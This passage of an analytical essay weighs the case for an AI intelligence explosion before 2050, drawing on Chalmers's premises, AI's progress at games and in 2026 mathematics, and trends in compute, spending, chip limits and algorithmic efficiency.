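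### Getting slightly beyond people, and getting far beyond them

Chalmers calls his second premise, that AI leads to AI+, the extension premise. It depends on whether the method that produces human-level AI is extendible, meaning that people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but it isn't extendible because nobody knows how to improve it to produce geniuses. Brain emulation has the same problem, because a more accurate copy of a brain isn't more intelligent. Machine learning seems extendible, since developers can enlarge the network, train it for longer or improve the learning algorithm.

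McDermott objected that no method can be extended without limit. Chalmers answered that the extension premise doesn't require unlimited extension, because a small improvement on human-level AI is enough for AI+. Getting from AI+ to superintelligence requires the proportionality thesis, that more intelligent systems are proportionately better at designing intelligent systems. Any single method would probably stop producing improvements before superintelligence, but if the thesis is true, better designers will keep finding new methods.

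Evidence that machines can beat people at something therefore supports the extension premise but not the proportionality thesis. For example, the best chess programs play far better than the world champion but can't design chess programs.

There is little direct evidence for proportionality. Chalmers points out that the difference between Alan Turing and an average person seems small compared with the difference between what they would design, since Turing would design a computer and the average person would design nothing important. But Turing built on other people's work, and one comparison between humans is weak evidence about what happens after ten rounds of improvement.

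A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences offered a good parody of the argument for an intelligence explosion. A "superteacher" who surpassed every existing teacher could train even better teachers, who could train better ones still, so there should be a teaching explosion. Nobody expects one, presumably because a teacher who is 10% better doesn't produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and because human brains can absorb only so much. AI design may differ on both points, but we need evidence that it does.

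Whether the thesis holds also depends on the scale. Suppose three successive systems score 100, 200 and 400 on some test, a gain of 100% each time. On a logarithmic scale they score 2, 2.3 and 2.6, and the gains fall from 15% to 13%. Chalmers accepts that almost any measure on which the argument works can be rescaled so that the argument fails, and asks for a measure that fits our ordinary idea of intelligence. For AI research, a more useful measure is how fast a system can improve the next one, which the fifth assumption covers.

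Even if the proportionality thesis were false, AI could still do a great deal through speed and numbers. Chalmers imagines a being that does in a second what the hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years. He thinks it would be close to superintelligent even if its algorithms were no better than ours. AI research wouldn't need such an extreme speedup. If a thousand copies of an excellent researcher thought fifty times as fast as a person, each would do a year's thinking in about a week. Experiments might not speed up nearly as much, but a limit on the quality of thought wouldn't by itself rule out an intelligence explosion.

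### How AI passed people at chess and Go

In 1967 Mac Hack, a program from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, became the first to enter human chess tournaments. It played like a weak club player, though it beat Dreyfus. Thirty years later IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

Go took less time. In 1998 a strong amateur beat one of the best Go programs after giving it a head start of 29 stones, an enormous handicap. In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in history, by four games to one. Only five months earlier, it had beaten the European champion, a much weaker professional. In May 2017 it beat the top-ranked player in the world.

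Chess programs kept improving after they reached the level of the champions. The highest rating any person has achieved is 2,882, while the best programs are rated around 3,600. Under the usual formula, a player rated 700 points below an opponent should score less than 2% of the available points. The comparison is rough, because programs get their ratings mostly by playing each other, but nobody doubts that the best programs would win.

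DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017) learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, given only the rules and no human games. Its neural network suggested moves and estimated who was winning, and a search procedure used those estimates to look further ahead. DeepMind then trained the network to match the search's better moves and predict the games' actual results, which made the next search stronger. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero, an earlier version that played only Go, won all 100 games against the program that had defeated Lee Sedol.

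A system can go from random moves to playing far better than the best humans without human examples, as AlphaGo Zero did. But the games it played had exact rules, a clear winner, and a simulator that could run millions of them quickly. Very little useful work has these features. AlphaGo Zero's improvement also slowed after the first few days, so the feedback loop took it well past human level, but its progress did not keep accelerating.

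### The mathematics of 2026

Mathematics is a better test than board games. A proof may need a concept that nobody has thought of, and there is no short list of legal moves. But as with games, a computer can check the result. Mathematicians can write a proof in a language such as Lean, and a small program then verifies every step.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released several hundred AI-generated results. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, called it one of the biggest days in mathematical history. The results included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, with a version in Lean. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than a standard approximation method is NP-hard, which almost all experts take to mean that no fast algorithm can do it. According to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof*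 (2026), three human researchers rushed to publish a milestone result of their own first after hearing rumours of the AI proof.

Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for many years, found that the proof used a completely new code (a way of representing information with built-in redundancy). She called it "alien craziness" in messages quoted on Aaronson's blog *Shtetl-Optimized*.

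OpenAI also released results on the exponent of matrix multiplication, ω. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n^ω steps when n is large, and for over fifty years nobody knew the smallest possible value of ω. The method taught in schools gives 3. Volker Strassen lowered the exponent to about 2.81 in 1969, and later work reached about 2.37. In October OpenAI proved that ω is at most 9/4. *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) soon explained the result and gave an explicit algorithm. On 24 November OpenAI released a 111-page proof that ω cannot be any lower, and a computer has checked part of it (Maier, 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*). With an exponent of 9/4, doubling the size of very large matrices multiplies the work by about 4.8, compared with 8 for the school method.

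An exponent above 2 goes against expert opinion. In a post about it, *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) recalled that colleagues had often been extremely confident that ω was 2. He had been sceptical, but he hadn't expected proving any bound above 2 to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP, the most famous open problem in computer science.

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is even more famous. It says that all the interesting zeros of a certain function lie on a single line, and it has important consequences for how the primes are distributed. Mathematicians had long known that the zeros lie within 1/2 of the line. By the autumn of 2026, AI had reduced this distance to 3/8 (Aaronson 2026, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*). On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a full proof that he had made with the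 company's model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean.

A day later, the volunteers who maintain Lean's mathematical library certified the proof. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports that dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had confirmed that it proved exactly the right statement, and several independent checkers had accepted the proof.

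Some of these results involved much more human help than others. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Alpöge guided Claude for months, whereas most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that the Riemann proof seems to have needed a human expert, though Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". So the Riemann proof shows what a mathematician and an AI system can do together, and the October results are better evidence of what AI can do with little help.

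People had singled out the Riemann hypothesis before it was proved, which answers a worry that was reasonable about earlier results, that AI companies only announce the famous problems that happen to be easy for AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky made this point in a comment reproduced by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, and added that a week earlier forecasters had still expected a proof around 2035. Aaronson (2026) recalls in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* that many academic computer scientists used to say the time to panic would be when AI solved problems of this rank.

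The best human performance is clearly not a limit for AI in mathematics. Yudkowsky argued that the methods used in mathematics should also make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including AI research. This is probably right for the parts of AI research with a clear score, such as making a training run faster. It's less obvious that these methods will make AI good at deciding which idea to spend the next six months on.

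### Reasons to expect a ceiling

Language models first learn by predicting text that people wrote. This does not necessarily limit them to the abilities of those people, because predicting a text can be harder than writing it. Someone can multiply two large primes and post the product followed by the factors, but a model would have to factor the product to predict them. Developers also train models on problems with checkable answers. The model tries many solutions, a checker marks them, and training makes the successful approaches more likely, whether or not any person has used them.

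AI has solved mathematical problems that had defeated everyone who tried them, which is strong evidence that human text does not set the limit on its ability in mathematics. Text could still set the limit in fields where models have little else to learn from. A shortage of good text could also slow progress, but that is a separate issue, covered under the fourth assumption.

A more serious concern is that many important tasks have no quick and reliable check. A Lean proof can be checked within hours, but a company's strategy may take years to succeed or fail, and experts may never agree about a philosophical argument. On this view, AI should improve quickly at tasks that are easy to check and slowly at others.

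The record supports this to some extent. Moshkovitz complained that the Unique Games paper was so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help, and that its citations were often irrelevant. The system was far better than her field at finding the proof but poor at explaining it, and a proof checker doesn't test whether writing is clear. However, the lack of a reliable check probably slows progress rather than stopping it. People learn to write well and choose good research questions from imperfect feedback, and developers can train AI on human ratings or on judgments from other models.

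AI's abilities are also uneven in ways that don't match what humans find difficult. In 2024 leading language models could write working programs but often miscounted the r's in "strawberry". Later models usually answered such questions correctly, so particular gaps can close. But the Unique Games paper shows that a system can still be far ahead of experts at one part of a job and behind them at another.

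Someone who expected AI to stay uneven was therefore right. The gaps matter most in long tasks. If a task has twenty steps and a system gets each one right 97% of the time, it will finish without an error only about 54% of the time, unless it notices its mistakes. The effect of a gap also depends on which ability is weak. Trouble with images, for example, would matter less for software research, which consists mostly of text and code, than for robots that build chip factories. With such a gap, AI could surpass people in most of the work that improves AI long before it matches them in nearly every domain.

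The AI researcher François Chollet rejects the idea that a system can increase its intelligence on its own. In *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), he argues that a mind is always adapted to a body and an environment, and that a human brain in an octopus's body would probably not survive for long. In his view, most human ability lies in language, tools, books and institutions. He reasons that no single person could invent computers from nothing, so a single brilliant AI system couldn't outpace civilisation either.

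This is a good objection to the idea of a lone machine that thinks its way to superintelligence. AlphaZero fits Chollet's account rather well, since it mastered a tiny environment and could do nothing outside it. But current AI systems learn from civilisation's books, use its software and can work in large teams that share results. If most of our ability comes from accumulated knowledge and tools, a system that can absorb nearly all of that knowledge and copy itself thousands of times has a considerable advantage.

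Chollet's account suggests that AI should be good at tasks close to its training and bad at unfamiliar ones. To test this, he created the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus in 2019, a set of visual puzzles in which a system has to work out a new rule from a few examples. GPT-3 solved none of the puzzles in 2020, and GPT-4o solved about 5% in 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 reached 87.5%, roughly the level of a capable person. Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills, given what a system already knows and how much experience it has had. Because o3 used a huge amount of compute, it did less well by that standard than its score suggests. Still, it's hard to maintain that such systems can only repeat what they have seen.

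His strongest remaining point is that intelligence needs something to learn from. However clever AI becomes, it won't know whether a new training method works until someone tries it, which takes compute and time. That would limit the speed of improvement, but it gives no reason for progress to stop near the level of the best human researchers. The chance that progress stops there before 2050 is probably below 5%. It is much more likely that AI will learn to run experiments before it learns to choose them well, so that people remain a bottleneck for some years.

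## Third assumption: computing hardware keeps growing

AI has improved partly because developers have used far more hardware. In 2012 researchers trained AlexNet, the image-recognition network that began the current boom, with about 5 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020 with about 3 × 10²³, over 600,000 times as many. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, training compute has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, mostly because developers spent more and partly because chips improved. An intelligence explosion before 2050 doesn't require compute to keep growing that fast until then.

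### What the growth consists of

The pace has been slightly faster for leading language models, about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). The figure is less certain for the latest models because companies have published little about them since early 2025.

The growth can be divided into higher spending and more chip performance per dollar. The cost of training has risen 3.5-fold a year, and since 2023 each dollar has bought about 49% more chip performance every year. Together these give 5.2-fold growth a year, close to the measured total. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for roughly three quarters of the growth and performance per dollar for the rest.

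Epoch AI found that each year since 2018, developers have used 1.69 times as many chips, chips have become 1.41 times as fast, and training runs have become 1.53 times as long. More chips therefore contributed about 40% of the growth in training compute, longer runs a third, and faster chips a little over a quarter.

| What grows | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Training compute of leading language models, since 2020 | 5× |
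| Cost of training | 3.5× |
| Chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49× |
| Number of chips in a training run, since 2018 | 1.69× |
| Speed of each chip, since 2018 | 1.41× |
| Length of a training run, since 2020 | 1.4× |
| Computing power of all AI chips sold, since 2024 | 2.5× |
| Total computing power of AI chips, since 2022 | 3.3× |

Longer training runs will soon stop contributing to growth. A developer who waits can start with better chips and algorithms, so a very long run may produce a worse model than a shorter one that began later. Epoch AI estimates that the longest worthwhile run is about nine months and expects leading developers to reach that length around 2027. Once runs stop getting longer, fivefold growth would fall to about 3.6-fold unless developers added chips faster.

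Training compute has also grown faster than the supply of chips, because the leading companies have been taking a larger share of that supply. OpenAI and Anthropic probably had 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If they start at 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples, they will have about 80% within five years. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the world total.

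### Moore's law

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip company Intel, noticed that the number of components on an economical chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he forecast a doubling every two years instead. In this form, Moore's law means growth of about 41% a year. It describes what the chip industry managed to do, and nothing in physics guarantees that it will continue.

Hardware progress has slowed in several ways. Until the mid-2000s, smaller transistors used proportionately less power, so engineers could run them faster without overheating the chip. Then power use stopped falling in proportion to size, and clock speeds have stayed at a few gigahertz ever since. Transistors also became harder to shrink. Intel used to introduce a new manufacturing process about every two years, but the successor to its 2014 process took five years to reach volume production.

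Over sixteen years, Moore's law multiplies the number of transistors on a chip by 256, while 4.4-fold annual growth multiplies training compute by about 20 billion. Most of the difference comes from buying more chips and running them for longer. Designers also gave up flexibility for speed by building chips that do little except multiply matrices and by using numbers with fewer bits. Reducing the number of bits can't help for much longer, since the latest chips already offer 4-bit arithmetic.

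The 49% yearly gain in performance per dollar leaves out the benefit of shorter numbers, because Epoch AI weights each operation by its length in bits. Performance per dollar rose only about 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Three years of data, with only one big change of chip generation, are a limited basis for a forecast to 2050. But Nvidia's GB300, from 2025, is about 37 times as cost-effective as its P100, from 2016, which also works out at 49% a year. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was 35% a year.

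### How long spending can keep growing

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX plan to spend up to $828 billion in 2026 on data centres, chips and other capital goods, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Fitzgerald (2026) calculated in *Follow the CAPEX* that the first four spent over $210 billion in the third quarter alone, 84% more than a year earlier. Since OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, the biggest spenders have increased their capital expenditure by 70% a year, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release*, which includes Oracle but not SpaceX.

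Epoch AI puts total capital spending on AI at nearly $1 trillion a year, or almost 1% of world output. Suppose this spending is $1 trillion in 2026 and keeps growing by 70% a year, while world output starts at $120 trillion and grows by 5% a year in current dollars.

| Year | AI investment | World output | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $1 trillion | $120 trillion | 0.8% |
| 2028 | $2.9 trillion | $132 trillion | 2.2% |
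| 2030 | $8.4 trillion | $146 trillion | 5.7% |
| 2032 | $24 trillion | $161 trillion | 15% |
| 2034 | $70 trillion | $177 trillion | 39% |
| 2036 | $202 trillion | $196 trillion | 103% |

AI investment would pass 10% of world output in 2032 and exceed all of it in 2036. Total investment today, including houses, roads and factories, is about a quarter of world output. Britain's railway mania, one of the largest investment booms in history, peaked at around 7% of national income in the 1840s.

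Changing the assumptions doesn't move the date much. If spending grew by only 40% a year, it would pass 10% in 2035. If AI doubled the growth of the world economy to 10% a year, the date would still be 2032.

A much larger economic boom could sustain spending for longer. Cunningham and colleagues describe a loop in which better AI raises output, higher output pays for more compute, and more compute makes AI better. This loop already operates inside AI companies, whose growing revenue pays for chips. Epoch AI's economic model *GATE* (2025) includes the same loop for the whole economy, along with the cost of building quickly and limits on energy and heat. But the loop could sustain 70% growth through the 2030s only if AI were already transforming the economy, and by then an intelligence explosion might well have happened.

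Spending could also slow long before 2032. In the third quarter of 2026, four of the five companies spent more on capital goods than their operations brought in, and worries about this helped cut the value of technology shares by over $1 trillion in a day at the end of October, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported. The companies will have to borrow more or raise money from shareholders, which so far they can do. The analyst firm TrendForce forecasts that spending by nine cloud companies will rise another 60% in 2027, to over $1.5 trillion, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. Microsoft did cut its 2026 plans by $5 billion, but because suppliers delivered late, not because it was short of money.

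### What growth remains afterwards

If spending grew only as fast as the economy, at 3% a year after inflation, and chips kept improving by 49% a year, the compute that developers could buy in a year would grow by about 53% annually. It would double every nineteen or twenty months, compared with every nine months now. If chips improved by 35% a year, the older estimate, it would double about every two years.

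This is still fast by the standards of almost any other industry. If yearly purchases of new compute keep growing at the present 2.5-fold a year until 2032 and then slow to 1.53-fold a year, they would rise about 240-fold in the first six years. The next 240-fold increase would take thirteen years, until about 2045.

The amount of compute in use would keep rising for a while even if purchases stopped growing. If chips last five years and purchases have been growing 2.5-fold a year, the chips in use add up to only about 1.65 times the latest year's purchases, because earlier purchases were much smaller. After five years of level purchases, the total would be five times one year's purchases, or about three times as much compute as before. So a halt in spending growth around 2030 would slow AI down, but researchers would still gain compute for a few more years.

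### Power, factories and memory

AI already uses tens of gigawatts of electricity, about as much as New York State, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Since mid-2024, the power capacity of the largest single site has doubled every ten months. If a one-gigawatt site kept growing at that rate, it would need as much electricity by 2036 as the whole world uses today.

Over the next few years, how quickly companies can get electricity to a particular place is a bigger constraint than the total supply. China added over 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, though most of it was solar and wind, which produce at full capacity only part of the time. In the United States, new connections to the grid can take years, so some AI companies have put gas turbines next to their data centres. A gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build. A power shortage could delay growth by a few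 years or move it to other countries, but it is unlikely to keep AI near its present size until 2050.

Chip production has its own bottlenecks. An AI chip combines a logic die, which does the calculations, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which feed it data. A process called advanced packaging joins them. In 2025 memory and packaging limited production, but logic dies did not, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Manufacturers can partly relieve such shortages by diverting capacity from other products. In December 2025 the memory maker Micron announced that it would stop selling memory to consumers so that it could supply AI data centres.

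Like the AI companies' growing share of compute, this works only until there is little left to take. Then growth requires new factories, which take years to build and need scarce equipment. ASML, for example, delivers only a few dozen of its most advanced chip-printing machines a year. Higher prices will bring more supply, but manufacturers remember earlier gluts and hesitate to build for demand that might disappear.

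### How far chips are from physical limits

The best-known limit on ordinary computing is Landauer's limit, the minimum heat released by erasing one bit of information, which is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. Nvidia's H100, the chip that researchers use as a standard unit, draws up to 700 watts and does about 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision. Each operation therefore takes roughly 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules, about 250 million times the limit for one bit. Because a single operation erases hundreds of bits, the true gap is smaller, and energy efficiency could improve perhaps a millionfold before reaching the limit.

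Davidson and colleagues reach the same figure, but they expect only about a hundredfold improvement from the current type of chip. Going further would require new kinds of devices. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, might in principle go beyond Landauer's limit, though nobody has built a useful large-scale version.

According to Epoch AI's figures, the computing capacity of the largest site doubles every seven months and its power every ten months, so computing per watt grows about 43% a year. At that rate, the hundredfold improvement would run out around 2040 and the millionfold one around 2065. Physical limits therefore don't prevent rapid growth in the next decade, but the slower growth of the 2040s might depend on a technology that doesn't exist yet. Making more chips would also add capacity, and Davidson and colleagues estimate that chip production could grow about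 100,000-fold before it ran short of energy on Earth.

### Whether the best chance comes while compute grows fast

An explosion may be more likely in the next several years than in any similar period afterwards, because spending can't grow at today's pace for long. We don't know whether an explosion needs ten times today's compute, a thousand times or a million times, so the chance of reaching the required amount in a given year depends on how much of that range developers cover that year. If compute grows 2.5-fold a year, they cover a factor of ten in two and a half years, but at 1.53-fold growth it takes nearly five and a half.

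Suppose, as an illustration, that each tenfold increase in compute has a 10% chance of starting an intelligence explosion. The yearly chance would be about 4% until 2032 and 1.8% after that. The leading companies can still increase their share of the world's compute, so their own compute could grow faster than the total, which would concentrate the chance even more in the next few years.

The later years still matter. In the same example, the six years before 2033 contribute 24 percentage points and the seventeen years after that contribute 31. If an explosion hasn't happened by 2033, the chance per year will have fallen by more than half, but seventeen years will remain. Someone who thinks current AI is already close to the threshold should put more of the probability in the early years. There is less reason to tie the date to compute for anyone who thinks current AI is missing something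 fundamental.

However, there may already be enough hardware. Davidson and colleagues estimate that a person learns everything they know with about 10²⁴ operations. The largest known data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s and could do that many operations in about half an hour at 40% of its maximum speed. Spread over thirty years, they come to about 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the capacity of one H100. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s. If software used chips as efficiently as people use their brains, those chips could run millions of automated researchers.

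These figures are rough because nobody knows how to compare a brain with a chip to within a factor of ten, or even a hundred. But the margin is large enough that hardware probably isn't what prevents human-level AI today. The main uncertainty is whether people or AIs can find such efficient software without more compute. Cunningham and colleagues point out that algorithmic progress has so far depended on growing compute, partly because experiments need it.

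Existing chips are at least becoming more useful. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to November 2026, while its raw compute grew 2.6-fold. Automated research consists largely of running agents, so the supply of automated researchers can grow faster than raw compute.

### AI that designs and builds chips

AI might also prevent hardware growth from slowing. It already contributes a little to chip design. Since 2020 Google has used an AI system to arrange components on its TPU chips, although outside researchers disputed that it did better than human designers. In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve suggested a small simplification to a circuit in a future TPU. These tools are useful, but people still run the design process, and a feedback loop would require AI to do most of the work.

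Even then, each round would take time in factories. Most of the delays below come from Davidson and colleagues, and the data centre figure comes from Epoch AI.

| Step | Time now | What could shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Start making a new chip design in an existing factory | Weeks | Already short |
| Make as many chips as already exist | About 12 months | Sending the new chips to the largest training runs first |
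| Put new manufacturing technology into existing factories | Months | Preferring designs that need no new equipment |
| Build a gigawatt data centre | About 2 years | Prefabricated parts and power plants on site |
| Build a new chip factory | Years | Robots and faster construction methods |

The twelve-month figure for replacing the stock of chips is based on Nvidia's revenue growth. The time is shorter when measured in computing power. Epoch AI estimates that total capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year, which means it doubles about every seven months.

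There is fairly good evidence that better design would raise performance per dollar. Historically, each doubling of all the effort and money put into hardware research has led to about five doublings of performance per dollar. But AI would supply only the thinking, and would still have to wait for laboratories and test equipment. Returns will probably also fall as chips get closer to physical limits. Davidson and colleagues still see about a 65% chance that a loop of AI-driven chip research would accelerate without software improvements.

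In theory, if robots can build everything a chip factory needs, including more robots, twice as many robots can build twice as much. How fast chip production grows then depends on how long each doubling takes. If robots took over this work in 2035 and capacity doubled every four years, roughly the time it takes to build a factory now, production would be about 13 times as large by 2050. If the robots cut the doubling time to one year, it would be about 33,000 times as large.

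Cutting the delay from years to many months seems realistic with very good robots, but cutting it to days would require a completely different way of making computers. Davidson and colleagues note that a population of fruit flies, brains included, can double in days, so nothing in physics requires new computing machinery to take years. But chips, unlike flies, require ultra-pure silicon and ASML's lithography machines, and a fly's brain can't run arbitrary software.

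Hardware loops are most likely to matter before 2050 if AI, improved by better software, has already shortened their delays. Otherwise they would probably begin too late and run too slowly to produce an explosion by themselves. Compute will almost certainly keep growing until 2050 unless a disaster or a ban intervenes. But there is perhaps a one in ten chance that it keeps growing at today's pace beyond the mid-2030s, and most of that chance depends on AI having already taken over much of the work.

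## Fourth assumption: software keeps improving

Software here means everything apart from hardware that makes an AI system better. It includes the architecture, which is how a neural network's parts are arranged, and the method that adjusts the network during training. It also includes the training data, which developers improve by filtering web pages, paying experts to write worked examples, and having one model write text for another to learn from. Most of this work improves pretraining, in which a model learns to predict an enormous amount of text. Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions and, in leading models since late 2024, to reason at length before it answers. Developers also give the finished model tools to search the web or run the code it writes.

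### How researchers measure it

Software improvements share no natural unit, so researchers measure them all as algorithmic efficiency, by tracking how much compute developers need to reach a fixed level of performance.

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, is a good example because so many people have retrained it. Cunningham and colleagues report that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match its pretraining loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. Training efficiency therefore rose about 2.55-fold a year on average, doubling about every 8.9 months.

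Training time isn't quite the same as compute, because better code can make a chip do more operations per second. But the difference seems to have been small in recent years. Since 2024, programmers have competed in the NanoGPT speedrun to train a small GPT-2-style model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Hans Gundlach (2026) found that nearly all the time they saved came from doing fewer operations. With the data and model size held fixed, he estimates a gain of about 30-fold since 2019, or 1.6-fold a year. With better data and better use of it, the gain is about 300-fold.

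Measuring progress by training cost gives another estimate. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy matched GPT-2's scores on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, about a six-hundredth of the original cost. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes (2026) roughly breaks down the reduction: sixfold from cheaper hardware, fivefold from better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from code better suited to the chips, and eightfold from better data. Excluding hardware, the gain is 100-fold, or 1.9-fold a year. So even for one small, old model, the estimated rate of software progress depends on whether we count better data and chip-specific code as software.

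### Competing estimates

The estimates for language models in general vary much more. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, analysed 231 models from 2012 to 2023, before reasoning models existed. They started from a standard formula:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of adjustable connections in the network, D is the amount of training text, and E is the error that remains however large N and D become. The other letters are constants. The paper then assumes that the effective values of N and D grow exponentially with the calendar year, and estimates the growth rates that best fit the data. In the best fit, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold gain in efficiency each year.

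In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with and without particular innovations and extrapolated the results to the scale of leading models. Their results account for a 3,360-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023, or 2.1-fold a year. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) studied the cost of running models. They found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen five- to tenfold a year, and they attribute about threefold a year to algorithms.

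*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author, Dwarkesh Podcast, 2026) combined each year's published training methods with each year's public datasets, from 2019 to 2025. In the small models tested, better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better methods reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

The highest estimates of software progress include gains from post-training. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gets its estimate by fitting a line through the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute so far. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and 50-fold.

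| Source | Period | What it measures | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dwarkesh Podcast | 2019–2025 | Methods and data together, in small models | 1.6× |
| Gundlach | 2019–2026 | GPT-2-sized models with fixed data | 1.6× |
| Gundlach and colleagues (experiments) | 2012–2023 | Known pretraining innovations, at leading scale | 2.1× |
| Cunningham and colleagues | 2019–2026 | Training time to reach GPT-2's loss | 2.55× |
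| Ho and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Pretraining compute to reach a fixed loss | 2.7× |
| Gundlach and colleagues (prices) | 2024–2025 | Cost of running open models, without hardware gains | 3× |
| Epoch AI | Around 2026 | All training, including post-training | 10× |
| MIRI | 2023–2025 | Catching up with existing models, including post-training | 16–60× |

If efficiency grows 1.6-fold a year, it would rise about 40-fold over the eight years to 2035. It would rise 6,600-fold if it grows threefold a year, and 100-million-fold if it grows tenfold a year. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds that this annual growth rate is the largest source of uncertainty in a model of a software-driven intelligence explosion.

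Part of the disagreement arises because catching up is easier than leading. A developer can use distillation, which trains a small model on a larger model's answers. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with only 3% of its training compute. The follower does save compute, but the 3% excludes the compute used to train the larger model, and distillation can't produce the first model at a new level. MIRI's figure is therefore better evidence of how quickly competitors can copy a capability than of how quickly the best AI improves.

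Efficiency can also rise faster when measured by benchmark scores than by loss, because good data for a particular benchmark may do little for general ability. Improvements overlap, too. Multiplying the separate gains from the innovations that Gundlach and colleagues tested would make a model 21.7 times as efficient, but their model with all of them together was only 7.9 times as efficient.

The data are also poor, because companies have published little about their training compute since 2024. In an extreme case given by Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. Taken literally, that is a fivefold gain in a month, or more than 200-million-fold a year. Statistical models avoid such absurd results but depend on other assumptions. Ho and colleagues assumed that every developer had equally good software at any given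 time, and the researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that this could make their estimate of the growth rate up to nine times too high.

A tenfold efficiency gain every year is hard to believe as a long-run rate. Epoch AI points out that it would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier and has a broadly similar design. That rate is easier to believe for the last two or three years, when post-training improved quickly from a low base. For pretraining alone, a two- to threefold gain per year seems about right, but that figure probably depends on compute continuing to grow.

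### Gains that appear only at large scale

Most of the innovations that Gundlach and colleagues tested save about the same proportion of compute in a large model as in a small one, and most save less than half. Two others saved much more. One was the transformer, a 2017 architecture that replaced the LSTM, which reads text one word at a time. A transformer learns more from each extra unit of compute, so its advantage grows with scale. The LSTM needed about eight times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly poor loss, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. By extrapolation, it would have needed 352 times as much at the scale of 2023.

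The other change corrected the balance between model size and the amount of training text. OpenAI researchers had advised in 2020 that extra compute should go mostly into larger models. DeepMind's Chinchilla paper showed in 2022 that models and datasets should grow at the same rate. Following the earlier advice wasted little compute in small models, but at the scale of 2023 it required about 3.7 times as much compute. Measured in doublings, these two changes account for 88% of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could explain.

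Measured efficiency can rise without any new invention. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of identical transformers with growing compute. Their efficiency rises 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, but doesn't rise at all when compared with a simpler transformer. The 63% comes entirely from compute growing about 4.1-fold a year. Once AI spending grows no faster than the economy, compute would grow roughly 1.53-fold a year. If the same relationship held, the gain would then be about 16% a year. With fixed compute, it would be zero.

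Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If A is 100 and T is 10, capability is 100, and better algorithms add nothing. Doubling compute to 20 raises capability to 400. Under this formula, even a brilliant automated researcher with a fixed stock of chips would soon run out of useful algorithmic improvements to find.

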